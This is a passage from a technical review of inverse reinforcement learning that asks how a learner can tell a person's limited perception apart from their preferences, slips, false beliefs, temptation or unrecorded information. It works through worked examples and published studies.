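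In the driving game, participants averaged 1.17 collisions when the other cars stayed out of view, 1.25 with no filter and 1.42 when the cars stayed in view. The totals across all twelve participants were 14, 15 and 17, so the out-of-view and no-filter conditions differed by only one collision. Seven participants preferred the out-of-view cars.

### Which gains need the estimate?

These results show that it matters whether a robot is in view, but not that the robot estimated anyone's viewing angle correctly. Fu and colleagues report the teams' performance but not the accuracy of the estimates, which they could have checked easily because they set the angle in every game. They also didn't compare their robot with one that knew the true angle or one that used a fixed guess.

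In the kitchen, a fixed guess at the person's field of view might have worked nearly as well as estimating it. The robot already has the direction the person is facing. If it stays within 15 degrees of that direction, with no wall between them, a person with any of the four tested fields of view can see it, so the estimate matters only when the robot is further to the side. Staying in view also raised the full-sight planner's average from 1.02 dishes to 1.50 when the simulated cook could see in all directions. A robot that assumed all-round vision would have had the right angle in those games. The view-aware robot that cooked steak also improved teamwork while using a fixed angle.

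Some of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the robot being visible. With the full-sight planner, the filter raised the average from 0.69 dishes to 0.91 when it kept the robot out of view, more than half the gain from keeping it in view. Perhaps that planner makes such poor choices that many changes to them would help.

The simulations were also unusually favourable to the estimate, since the simulated cooks followed the same rules that the robot used to interpret them. The study with real people avoids this problem, but its participants chose jobs from a menu and could choose to look for an item only after seeing the robot carry it. A robot that stayed in view therefore gave them more to do, which probably explains part of the large difference in completed jobs.

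Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement in the motorway game to cars speeding up and spreading out as they left the driver's view, which cleared the road. Cars could follow a rule of speeding up and giving the driver more room without knowing how wide the driver's field of view is. An accurate estimate should matter more when a robot has to decide whether someone missed a particular object, for instance before warning them about it, but neither game tested this.

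### How to test the estimate itself

Other studies have compared their estimates of what people know with the truth. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers from a person's actions what they have misunderstood about a task. In simulated cooking, it located misunderstandings with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Guessing among the kinds of misunderstanding in its training data scored 0.50.

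The researchers also withheld instructions from 20 real players, so they knew what each player was missing. The system found and corrected about 90% of these gaps in knowledge, but only 56% of its corrections were needed. Measuring only team performance could have missed the unnecessary corrections, because the players improved anyway.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, tested whether a robot car could tell if a driver was paying attention. They told eight people to drive in a simulator while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of the driver or edged into a junction, because attentive and distracted drivers should react differently. The car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted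 ones. The estimates were more accurate when the car probed drivers this way than when it only watched them.

A cooking robot could test what its partner can see in a similar way. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers people towards situations in which different goals would lead to different actions. The robot adds up how much the predicted actions differ between each pair of goals, and weighs this against progress on the task. The same calculation could compare combinations of goal and viewing angle instead of goals alone. For example, a plate 40 degrees to the side would help the robot tell a 30-degree view from a 90-degree view, but only if the cook needs a plate. The robot would need to find out what she is making before testing what she can see.

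### From the viewing angle to the reward

None of the cooking robots learns a reward function. Sadigh and colleagues used IRL beforehand to learn one for a typical driver, but they represented distraction by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. Their model therefore represents a driver looking at her phone as someone who cares less about avoiding collisions. This may predict how she drives, but it repeats the full-view error by treating her inattention as a difference in what she wants.

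To learn rewards as well, the robot of Fu and colleagues would need to replace its fixed priorities with a range of possible reward functions R. Some of these might include a dislike of washing up, for example. It would then update the probability of each combination:

new P(θ, R) ∝ P(action | history, θ, R) · old P(θ, R)

Four angles and 100 reward functions make 400 combinations. For each, the robot would have to predict how someone with that view and those preferences would plan, which would take much more computation than checking a list of rules.

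The robot would also need situations in which only one of the two explanations is possible, and it could help create them by steering into the cook's view. If it carries a clean plate right in front of her and she still starts with the onions, she can't have missed the plate, so her choice is evidence about what she prefers. Once the robot knows her preferences, it can leave plates at different angles to find out how widely she sees. Researchers could then remove the mask from the screen and check whether the learned reward function, combined with the wider view, predicts what she does next.

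## What choices alone cannot settle

If a learner can't verify what a demonstrator saw, poor sight and a lack of interest can explain the same actions equally well, and watching for longer won't show which explanation is right.

Suppose a woman passes a bread stall every morning. Each day the stall has one kind of loaf, rye or white with equal probability, and a small sign shows which. She buys a loaf on 73% of rye mornings and 73% of white mornings. Perhaps she can't read the sign, or she reads it and likes both kinds equally.

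### Three explanations with the same likelihood

The table gives three explanations of her behaviour. The values are relative to walking on, and take the price into account.

| What she wants | Can she read the sign? | Rye loaf | White loaf | Value she expects from buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye | No | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| White | No | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Either | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If she can't read the sign, she expects the average of the two loaves. Under softmax choice with β = 1, she buys with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 in all three cases, whichever loaf is on sale. A record in which she buys on k mornings out of n therefore has the same probability under each explanation:

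0.73ᵏ · 0.27ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by this number, so the odds between the explanations don't change. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for them still has equal probabilities after a thousand mornings.

The same problem arises for anyone who can't tell two states apart. Let b(s) be her belief and u(a, s) her reward for action a in state s. If every percept is equally likely in both states, nothing she sees helps her decide which one she is in, so in both she values each action at

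ū(a) = Σₛ b(s) · u(a, s)

Suppose a second person sees the state perfectly, but their reward for each action is ū(a) whatever the state. Each action has the same value for both people, so they behave alike under any rule that turns values into choices. Anyone who can't tell the states apart therefore behaves the same as some person who can, but whose reward doesn't depend on the state.

A learner may still lean towards one explanation because of its prior beliefs. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that she can't read the sign, 45% that she can and prefers one kind of loaf, and 5% that she can and likes both equally. Her behaviour gradually rules out the second possibility, and the probability that she can't read the sign rises to 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91. Watching her for longer won't change that figure, which depends on how rare the learner initially thought indifference was.

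The full-view assumption is particularly hard to refute. Suppose a learner assumes that the woman sees everything, but lets her reward depend on the state and action in any way at all. It can then reproduce any pattern of single choices exactly, provided that every action sometimes occurs in every state, by setting

u(a, s) = log P(a | s) / β

Single choices will never give such a learner evidence against its own assumption, but behaviour over several steps can, as when the woman in Tiger listens twice before she opens a door.

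### What acting differently shows

Let h be the woman's history, meaning her prior and everything she has seen and done so far. The state can affect her next action only through what she perceives, so

P(a | s, h) = Σₒ P(o | s, h) · P(a | o, h)

The last factor doesn't depend on the state. If two states give every percept o the same probability, the sums are equal and she acts alike in both. So if she acts differently in two states after the same history, her percepts must differ too, and she can tell the states apart at least some of the time. This holds whatever she wants and however sensibly she chooses. But acting alike in two states doesn't show that she can't tell them apart.

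The size of the difference sets a minimum for how well she sees. Suppose she buys on 80% of rye mornings and 50% of white ones. Someone who knew only whether she bought a loaf could guess "rye" when she did and "white" when she didn't, and would be right 65% of the time. Her purchase can't contain more information about the loaf than she had, so her own view must allow her to be right at least that often. She may see much better than this, because she could read the sign perfectly but care only slightly which loaf is on sale.

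*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) examines which mistaken choices make sense for someone who has to give something up to get information. One of its lemmas shows that, in general, whatever a person saw must be at least as informative as their choices reveal.

The test can go wrong if the learner pools different histories. Suppose the stall has rye on 80% of Mondays and 20% of Tuesdays, and the woman knows this but can't read the sign. If she always buys on Mondays and never on Tuesdays, she buys on 80% of rye days and 20% of white ones. A learner that pooled the two days would conclude that she reads the sign, even though her choice on a given day of the week doesn't vary with the sign.

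### When the learner doesn't know how she chooses

So far, the learner has known how the woman turns her beliefs and desires into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without that knowledge. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. Poor sight, forgetfulness and bad habits are all part of the planner. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) is the policy the learner observes.

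Any reward function fits any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple pairs that fit whatever someone does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces this behaviour.
- She gets a reward for exactly the actions she takes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for exactly the actions she takes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

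An assistant that can't rule out any reward function can't limit the harm it might do. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably exclude these strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and the three strange ones need only a few more lines of code. Reversing a sensible pair also adds little code, just a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The reversed person wants the opposite and always does the opposite of what would get it, so she acts exactly like the original in every environment, and watching her in more places can't separate the two.

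The argument that the sensible pair is more complicated than the strange ones is weaker, and they state it as a conjecture. A realistic account of someone's biases needs many exact numbers, such as how much an irrelevant figure affects what that person will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the observed policy doesn't determine those numbers. The argument also depends on the choice of programming language, because a program's length varies between languages. One could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, and there is no agreed rule for calling such a language unreasonable.

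Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that people don't try to get the opposite of what they want, but they call this a normative assumption, which the designer has to supply because the learner can't get it from behaviour. They suggest that people share many such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's preferences. The result is therefore a problem for a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. A learner that assumes the woman does her best with what she can see can rule out the reversed pair, but it still can't decide between the three explanations at the bread stall, because she chooses equally sensibly in all of them.

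### Separating beliefs from values

Decision theorists have long faced a similar problem with bets. Suppose a woman is offered two tickets, one for a free ice cream if tomorrow is sunny and one for a free ice cream if it rains. She values the first at 3 units and the second at 1.5. She may think sun and rain are equally likely, and that an ice cream is worth 6 units in the sun and 3 in the rain. Or she may think the probability of sun is two thirds, and that an ice cream is worth 4.5 units in any weather. Both explanations give the tickets the same values.

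The difficulty comes from the formula for expected value, which contains belief and reward only as a product:

Σₛ b(s) · u(a, s)

If the learner doubles the belief in one state and halves every reward in it, the product of belief and reward is unchanged. It can then rescale all the beliefs to add up to 1, and the rewards to match. This is the problem of state-dependent utility. The usual solution is to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, so any remaining difference must come from belief. That assumption doesn't suit IRL very well, because a reward function R(s, a) is supposed to depend on the state.

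*Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016), an economist's review of research on attention, starts from a 1960 observation by Block and Marschak. Ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive. Recording the true state along with each choice can partly separate the two.

### Testing a goal without knowing what she saw

*A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2011) gives a way to test a goal without an observation model. The learner has to know how often each state occurs and how often the person chooses each action in each state. The test assumes that the person takes the best action given what she perceives, and that her beliefs match the true frequencies. The second assumption, called rational expectations, stops the learner from offsetting a change in the assumed beliefs with a change in the reward, as it could in the ice cream example.

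The condition is called "no improving action switches". For every action a that she sometimes chooses, and every alternative b,

Σₛ P(s) · P(a | s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

The sum is how much worse off she would be, on average, if she did b every time she now does a. She could make that switch without seeing anything more, so if it would make her better off, she can't have been doing her best.

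The proof is short. If percept o leads her to choose a, then a must be at least as good as b given that percept:

Σₛ P(s | o) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

If we multiply this by the probability of o and sum over all the percepts that lead to a, the percepts drop out, leaving only how often she chooses a in each state. Caplin and Martin also proved the converse. If a reward function passes every such comparison, someone with that reward function and some limited view could have made exactly these choices. They prove this by constructing a person with just one percept for each action.

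Suppose a bread van parks in the left or right street with equal probability. A woman goes to the correct street 70% of the time, and the learner doesn't know how well she sees. If finding the van is worth 1 unit and missing it is worth nothing, the comparison for her trips to the left is

0.5 · 0.7 · (1 − 0) + 0.5 · 0.3 · (0 − 1) = 0.2

The comparison for her trips to the right gives the same result, so wanting bread passes the test. If she wanted to avoid the van, both results would be −0.2, because she could do better by swapping the two streets. So the learner can rule out this reversed goal.

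The next table gives the results of testing "she wants bread" against different behaviour:

| How often the van is on the left | Goes left when it is there | Goes right when it is there | Result for left trips | Result for right trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | −0.30 |

In the second row, she usually goes to the van when it is on the left and usually avoids it when it is on the right, which looks like a change of preference. A full-view learner with a softmax model would infer that she likes the left street. But the behaviour also fits someone who wants bread, sees poorly and goes left unless she has a good reason not to.

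In the last two rows, neither wanting bread nor avoiding it passes the test. Always going left would find the van on 80% of days, which is more often than she finds it. Only complete indifference fits, and Caplin and Martin exclude that because it would fit any behaviour. The result in the third row depends heavily on the assumption of rational expectations. A woman who has just moved to the town may think the two streets are equally likely, and she could then sensibly look for bread and go to the correct street 70% of the time. The test would reject her true goal because she doesn't know where the van usually goes. Caplin and Martin therefore intend it for familiar situations, in which people have learned from experience what tends to happen.

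The test only narrows the rewards to a range. Suppose the van is worth 1 unit when it is on the left and r units when it is on the right. If the two sides are equally frequent and 70% of her choices are correct, r can be anything from 0.43 to 2.33. If 90% were correct, r could be anything from 0.11 to 9. Better sight makes her choices less informative about how much she wants each reward, because she rarely has to risk one for the other.

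Real choices have passed the test. In Caplin and Martin's experiment, people made many mistakes but always satisfied the condition. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which people saw 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. When a correct answer earned the smallest prize, people were right 67% of the time. Both comparisons come to about 0.17 for the goal of answering correctly and −0.17 for the goal of answering wrongly. A learner could have worked out people's goal from these answers without knowing anything about their eyesight.

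### When she also decides how long to look

In Tiger, the woman chooses how long to listen as well as which door to open. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) extends the test to such tasks. The learner knows where the tiger was and which door she opened, but not what she heard or how accurately she hears. It observes her in at least two environments that have different rewards for the final choice but the same hearing accuracy and penalty for listening.

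The one-step theory can be used here because everything she hears before she opens a door can count as one large percept. Caplin and Martin's condition then applies to which door she opens. A second condition, "no improving attention cycles", applies to how long she listens. It requires that she could not gain by swapping her ways of listening between environments.

Suppose she opens the correct door in 85% of the games in one series and 97% in another. A correct choice is worth r₁ units in the first series and r₂ in the second, and a wrong one is worth nothing. If she exchanged her ways of listening, she would do the same amount of listening overall, so the exchange must not increase her winnings:

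0.85 · r₁ + 0.97 · r₂ ≥ 0.97 · r₁ + 0.85 · r₂

This is true only if r₂ is at least as large as r₁. The learner can therefore tell that she cares at least as much about the second series as about the first, without knowing how well she hears.

It can infer more if it also has data on how often she listened. Suppose she listened once per game in the first series and 2.7 times on average in the second, and each listen subtracts 1 unit. In the second series, she gave up 1.7 more units to gain 12 percentage points of accuracy, a trade she didn't think worthwhile in the first. A correct choice must therefore be worth at most about 14 units in the first series and at least about 14 in the second.

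The learner only has to check a list of inequalities. Each new environment adds inequalities and can narrow the range of rewards that fit. When Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy needed a single estimate, they chose the one that satisfied the inequalities by the widest margin. That estimate recovered the penalties for wrong choices with up to 95% accuracy.

These conditions compare her only with strategies she used in other environments, so someone who listens badly everywhere can pass. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* points out that a constant reward combined with effortless listening always satisfies the conditions. It recommends requiring every inequality to hold by some margin, which the designer has to choose. If the learner knows neither the rewards nor how much effort it takes to gather information, the range of possible answers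 may be too wide to be useful.

The same work has a version for searches, in which someone looks in one place after another until they find an object. For each true location of the object, the learner needs to know how often, on average, the searcher looks in each place. This version assumes that looking in a given place always takes the same effort. That would suit a person checking drawers within reach, but not one walking around a town, because the distance to each place depends on where they are.

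### Evidence that separates the explanations

To find out why the woman at the bread stall buys both loaves equally often, a learner needs a situation in which the three explanations predict different behaviour. The table gives the probability that she buys a loaf after various changes:

| | Wants rye, can't read the sign | Wants white, can't read the sign | Likes both, can read the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
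| No change | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Bread costs 1 unit more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rye on 90% of mornings | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Large sign, rye morning | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Large sign, white morning | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The most direct method is to change what she can see, as when a clear morning revealed the coffee drinker's taste. If she wants rye, about ten mornings with a large sign will typically make that explanation 20 times as likely as indifference. The learner has to assume that the sign changes only what she can see. But a large sign might also attract her to the stall, and when fog lifts, the walk becomes more pleasant and the shops become visible. The learner must also know that the new view gives her the information she needs. If she still buys both loaves equally often, she may like them equally, or she may not understand the language on the sign.

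Observing her in several environments helps only if they differ in a way that tells the explanations apart. Trying more prices doesn't help, because raising the price lowers the value of every loaf equally. Making rye more common separates the explanations only if she knows about the change, but she doesn't need to be able to read the sign. Her tastes must also stay the same across environments, and so must her sight, unless the learner has a model of how it changes.

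The assumption of constant sight often fails. In the experiment with the red and blue balls, accuracy was 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% when the prize for a correct answer was 5, 40, 70 and 95 points. The display was equally hard to judge at every prize level, so people must have looked more carefully when they had more to gain. Caplin and colleagues found similar changes when people counted balls or identified the most common shape, but no strong evidence of a change when people judged angles. A learner that assumed constant sight in the first three tasks would attribute some of this extra care to something else. The weaker assumption behind "no improving attention cycles", that careful looking is equally burdensome in every environment, was consistent with the choices in both of Dean and Neligh's experiments.

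If an accurate eye tracker shows that she never looks towards the sign, and the letters are too small to read out of the corner of her eye, she can't have read it. If she does look, she may still not take it in, as Biswas and colleagues found with drivers. Even a perfect record of her gaze wouldn't settle what she wants. Not looking can explain why she acts the same whatever the sign says, but it can also result from indifference, since someone who likes both loaves equally has no reason to look.

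The learner can measure the woman's sight separately by using a task whose reward it already knows. Suppose she is allergic to nuts, and the sign on some mornings lists nuts in the loaf. If she buys as often on those mornings as on others, she can't be reading the sign. If she nearly always walks on, she can read it, which suggests that her equal purchases of rye and white reflect her tastes. This works only if the learner is right about the allergy and the woman reads the sign just as carefully when it matters less. The results with the coloured balls give a reason to doubt the second condition, since she may check for nuts and ignore the rest of the sign.

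In the laboratory, researchers can make the reward known by paying for correct answers. The prizes in the ball experiment were chances of winning a fixed sum, so 40 points meant a 40% chance. Under expected utility theory, 40 points are then worth exactly eight times as much as 5, however much a person values the money. Researchers therefore don't have to assume that everyone values money in proportion to its amount.

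If no such evidence is available, the learner can still work out how much the ambiguity matters. Lazzati and Metelli define the "uninformativeness" of evidence for a particular task as the worst-case loss of the learner's most cautious choice. Suppose an assistant is buying bread for the woman at a shop that has both kinds. Either loaf could leave her 4 units worse off than the other would. Buying nothing could leave her at most 3 units worse off, so it is the most cautious choice, and the uninformativeness is 3. But if the stallholder only wants to predict how many loaves she will buy next month, the same evidence has an uninformativeness of zero, since all three explanations predict the same number.

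## Telling limited sight apart from slips, false beliefs and missing records

A cook is supposed to put salt in the soup but puts in sugar. Perhaps the two jars look alike to her. She might also have reached for the wrong jar by accident, believed that sugar thickens soup, or given in to a craving for something sweet. The sugar may not even be a mistake, if a guest asked for a sweeter soup before the learner began recording.

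Each explanation calls for a different kind of help. Labels on the jars help a cook who can't tell sugar from salt, but they do little for a careless one. Even with unlimited data, researchers can't always separate what a person can see from what they want by behaviour alone (see "What choices alone cannot settle"), so some simplify the problem by studying people whose goal they already know.

### Blind spots and slips

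Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, separate blind spots from execution noise. A blind spot is a feature of the scene that the person can't perceive. Execution noise covers the errors that people make even when they perceive everything correctly. In their model, each action comes about like this:

1. A list b marks every feature of the state as visible or hidden to the person, and stays the same throughout the task.
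2. The person gets an observation o, which is the state without the hidden features.
3. She fills the gaps with a guess, which gives her a complete state ŝ that she takes for the real one.
4. She takes the best action for ŝ with probability 1 − η, and a random action with probability η (eta).

The learner knows the true state and the best action in every state, and runs the model backwards:

P(b, η | actions) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · Πᵢ Σ P(ŝ | oᵢ) · P(aᵢ | ŝ, η)

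The product is over her actions, and the sum is over every state she might have thought she was in. In small problems, a computer can check every combination of b and η. In larger ones, it estimates the probabilities of these combinations by sampling b and η in turn.

Suppose a kitchen has 14 jars and a cook needs salt ten times. She takes the salt six times and the sugar four times. If she can't tell them apart and takes a random jar 10% of the time, she picks each with probability 0.457. If she can tell them apart and only makes slips, her four mistakes should be spread over all 13 wrong jars. Even with the slip rate that best fits her choices, those choices are about 9,500 times less likely if she only makes slips than if she can't tell salt from sugar.

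Most of this evidence comes from the 12 jars she never touched. If the kitchen had only salt and sugar, the two explanations would fit about equally well, with slips ahead by a factor of 1.2. A learner can therefore recognise a blind spot from mistakes that stay within a group of similar things, but only if the person could have made other mistakes.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. The agent couldn't see colour, treated every object as green, and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 actions, the learner gave a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the agent knew where the object was but not its colour. The learner was much worse at estimating how often the agent acted at random. It considered rates from 1% to 40% and favoured 40%.

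Including the slip rate in the model still helped. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a learner that assumed a rate of 1% inferred extra blind spots to explain the random actions. The full-view model in the food truck experiments made the opposite mistake, treating limited sight as random error.

In the second test, people had two minutes to memorise a menu of three dishes and then prepared 25 dishes, with a one-minute reminder after every five. The researchers included salt and sugar in the recipes but gave no sign in the kitchen of which was which. About 7% of the 2,420 recorded actions were mistakes with salt or sugar, and about 17% were other mistakes, such as leaving out an ingredient.

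The learner had to work out which of the 14 storage places held something the person couldn't identify. It considered up to three such places, which gives 470 possible answers, so a random guess would be right 0.2% of the time. The learner identified exactly the two correct places for about 30% of the participants. It also inferred that people most often mistook the salt for sugar. A version that assumed a slip rate of 1% did very badly, and one that assumed 20%, close to the true rate, did only slightly better than the full model.

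This is far better than chance, but the exact answer was still wrong about 70% of the time, even though the learner knew the recipes and the researchers had created the blind spot themselves. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that when people make many errors, it can be hard to tell whether they have a blind spot and make few slips, or have no blind spot and make many slips.

Their model also leaves out some useful evidence. The cook in the model guesses what is in the jar and acts as if she were certain, so she never tastes the powder. Real cooks do, and a cook who stops to taste is probably unsure what is in the jar, because someone whose hand slips has no reason to check.

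Another test is to give the person a better view. *Simulating Human Audiovisual Search Behavior* (2026) compares people's errors with those of a simulated searcher that looks and listens for a target. People most often made errors because something blocked their view of the target from where they started, and the simulation reproduced all of these errors. It reproduced 43% of another type of error, and on the same map both people and the simulation chose correctly once they had walked closer. The researchers set aside cases in which people had forgotten the target's colour or location. Walking closer would probably not correct those errors.

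A cook who misremembers the recipe is harder to classify. She makes the same mistake every time, so random noise is a poor description of it, but she can see well. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' noise term includes wrong beliefs about the world along with carelessness and lack of practice, and they suggest that future models separate these causes.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

People can see a situation clearly and still be wrong about what their actions will do. Drivers skid on ice, for example, because they expect the brakes to work as usual. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from behaviour. They assume, as in inverse rational control, that the person acts almost optimally given her beliefs, but they estimate only her beliefs about the transition probabilities.

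Suppose a woman steers a cart with four unlabelled buttons. She presses one, and the cart rolls backwards into a flowerbed. She may have wanted it there, or she may have been trying to reach the gate on the left and thought the button would move the cart left. If her goal is known to be the gate, only the false belief explains her choice. The method therefore needs tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say it could in principle work without them, but that inferring a person's actual beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

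It also needs several different tasks. If the woman always heads for the gate, she might think that the button moves the cart left, or that it brings the cart to the gate from anywhere. When she has to reach a shed further to the left, she will press the same button only if she holds the first belief.

The method uses softmax choice. Let T be the transition probabilities she believes in, and V(s′) the value she expects from state s′ onwards. If her action values Q are consistent with T, the following error is zero for every state and action:

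δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The learner adjusts Q and T together to minimise

−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum is small when Q makes her actions likely, and the second is small when Q would be correct in the world she believes in. The constant ρ (rho) sets how strictly the learner enforces this second condition. Each task has its own Q, but all tasks share one T. Because the learner adjusts Q and T together, it doesn't have to solve a complete planning problem for every T it considers.

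In a simulated grid, the researchers scrambled the user's controls, so that "left" might move the user down. The learner recovered the user's beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and much more easily when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied from place to place. In another simulation, the user thought that the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they only changed it. The user kept overshooting the target, and the learner correctly inferred that the user believed the object had no inertia.

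Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred beliefs to learn an unknown reward. Ordinary IRL failed in the grid with scrambled controls because it assumed the user knew what the buttons did. With the inferred beliefs, the same algorithm recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than first learning the beliefs on tasks with known rewards.

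Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites served as a task, and the learner used five attempts at each. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. Their actions made the most sense in a slower version of the game.

The researchers used this result to help the players. Whenever someone pressed a button, the program computed what that button would have done in the slower game and took the action with the most similar effect in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, not a statistically significant change.

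The difference between those two answers fits the idea that players had expected their actions to have different effects. The better landings are weaker evidence, because the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. A player who knew the physics but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the true rules but plan with simpler ones because the true ones take too much thought.

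Poor sight could also cause late braking if a player sees the craft's speed as lower than it is. To tell this apart from underestimating gravity, a researcher could show the player a still picture, state the craft's speed, and ask where the craft will be a second later. A player who only misjudges speed should answer correctly, while one who underestimates gravity should place the craft too high. A false belief about what an action does should also cause errors in the same direction whatever the person's goal, and those errors should shrink with experience.

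### Not knowing, or giving in

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who have limited knowledge and who also depart from rational choice by making plans and then abandoning them. It models this inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience.

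Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 units to a woman, a donut is worth 6, and k is 1. The café is six steps away, and the route passes a donut shop after four. At the start, the café is worth 10/7 = 1.43 to her and the donut 6/5 = 1.20, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes into the donut shop.

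Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't foresee giving in. A sophisticated planner does foresee it, so she compares a donut worth 1.20 with a café meal reached by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If that route is seven steps long, the meal is worth 10/8 = 1.25, and she takes the longer route.

A learner who sees only the paths must consider other explanations. Someone who ends up at the donut shop might like it best. If she walked past a nearer branch of the same chain, she might not have known it was open. Someone who takes the long way might have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues' learner puts a prior on the person's tastes, her beliefs about which places are open, her impatience, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how often she slips. It then calculates how likely the path is under each combination.

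Three experiments compared the results with people's judgements. In the first, 120 participants learned that the diner knew which places were open and had previously preferred the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation, with the diner either giving in to it or avoiding it.

In the second experiment, participants didn't know what the diner knew and had seen no earlier outings. They wrote 31 explanations of their own for the walk that ended at the donut shop and 40 for the long way round. The model and the participants agreed on the three best explanations in each case, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The model ranked temptation lower because it can explain the diner's choice only if her tastes fall within a narrow range. In the example above, the café has to be worth between 8.4 and 18 units. If it were worth less, she would have set off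 for the donut shop from the start, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the donut shop.

In the third experiment, 50 participants saw a diner choose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, treating the long walk there as an effort to avoid temptation. Of the participants, 54% said the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the margin of error is seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The responses do show that many people don't assume someone prefers what they choose most often.

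Temptation and limited sight can be hard to separate because a person often first sees something just as she gets close to it. The woman who turns into the donut shop may have given in, or she may only just have noticed a shop she likes better than the café. Her next outing would help to tell which. She should go straight to the donut shop if she has discovered a favourite, but set out for the café and give in again if she is naive about temptation. Similarly, someone who took the long way because she thought the noodle shop was open has no reason to take it again once she knows the shop has closed for good, while someone avoiding donuts still has one.

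### When the person saw more than the record holds

In all these cases, the learner has at least as much information about the scene as the demonstrator. When records are missing, it has less, as in Benac and colleagues' example, where doctors saw a blood pressure reading that the dataset left out.

People act the same way in situations that differ in the record if they can't see the difference. When the record leaves out something they can see, they act differently in situations that look the same in the record. Slips also cause this second pattern, so the learner has to decide how far to trust the people it is watching.

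Benac and colleagues assume that the experts chose almost perfectly, and ask how much unrecorded information would be needed for that to be true. Each episode, such as one patient's stay, gets its own adjustment z to a reward function that all the episodes share:

r(z, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · z(k, a)

Here x is what the record shows, r̄ is the shared reward, and κ is close to 1 when x is near a chosen point μₖ and close to 0 when it is far. Each number in z therefore makes one action more or less attractive in one region of the data. The aim is to find the smallest adjustments that bring the mismatch between the experts' actions and the best policy below a set level. Without a preference for small adjustments, the answer would be meaningless because z could encode every action the expert took.

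The algorithm first runs ordinary IRL, with all adjustments set to zero, to find the reward function that best explains the behaviour from the record alone. It then freezes that reward function and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size, so that they account only for what the record can't explain.

The table shows how many of the experts' actions each phase matched and the average size of the adjustments. For the navigation tasks, it counts only actions in places where the hidden information mattered.

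| Task | What the learner could see | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
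| Simulated cancer treatment | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
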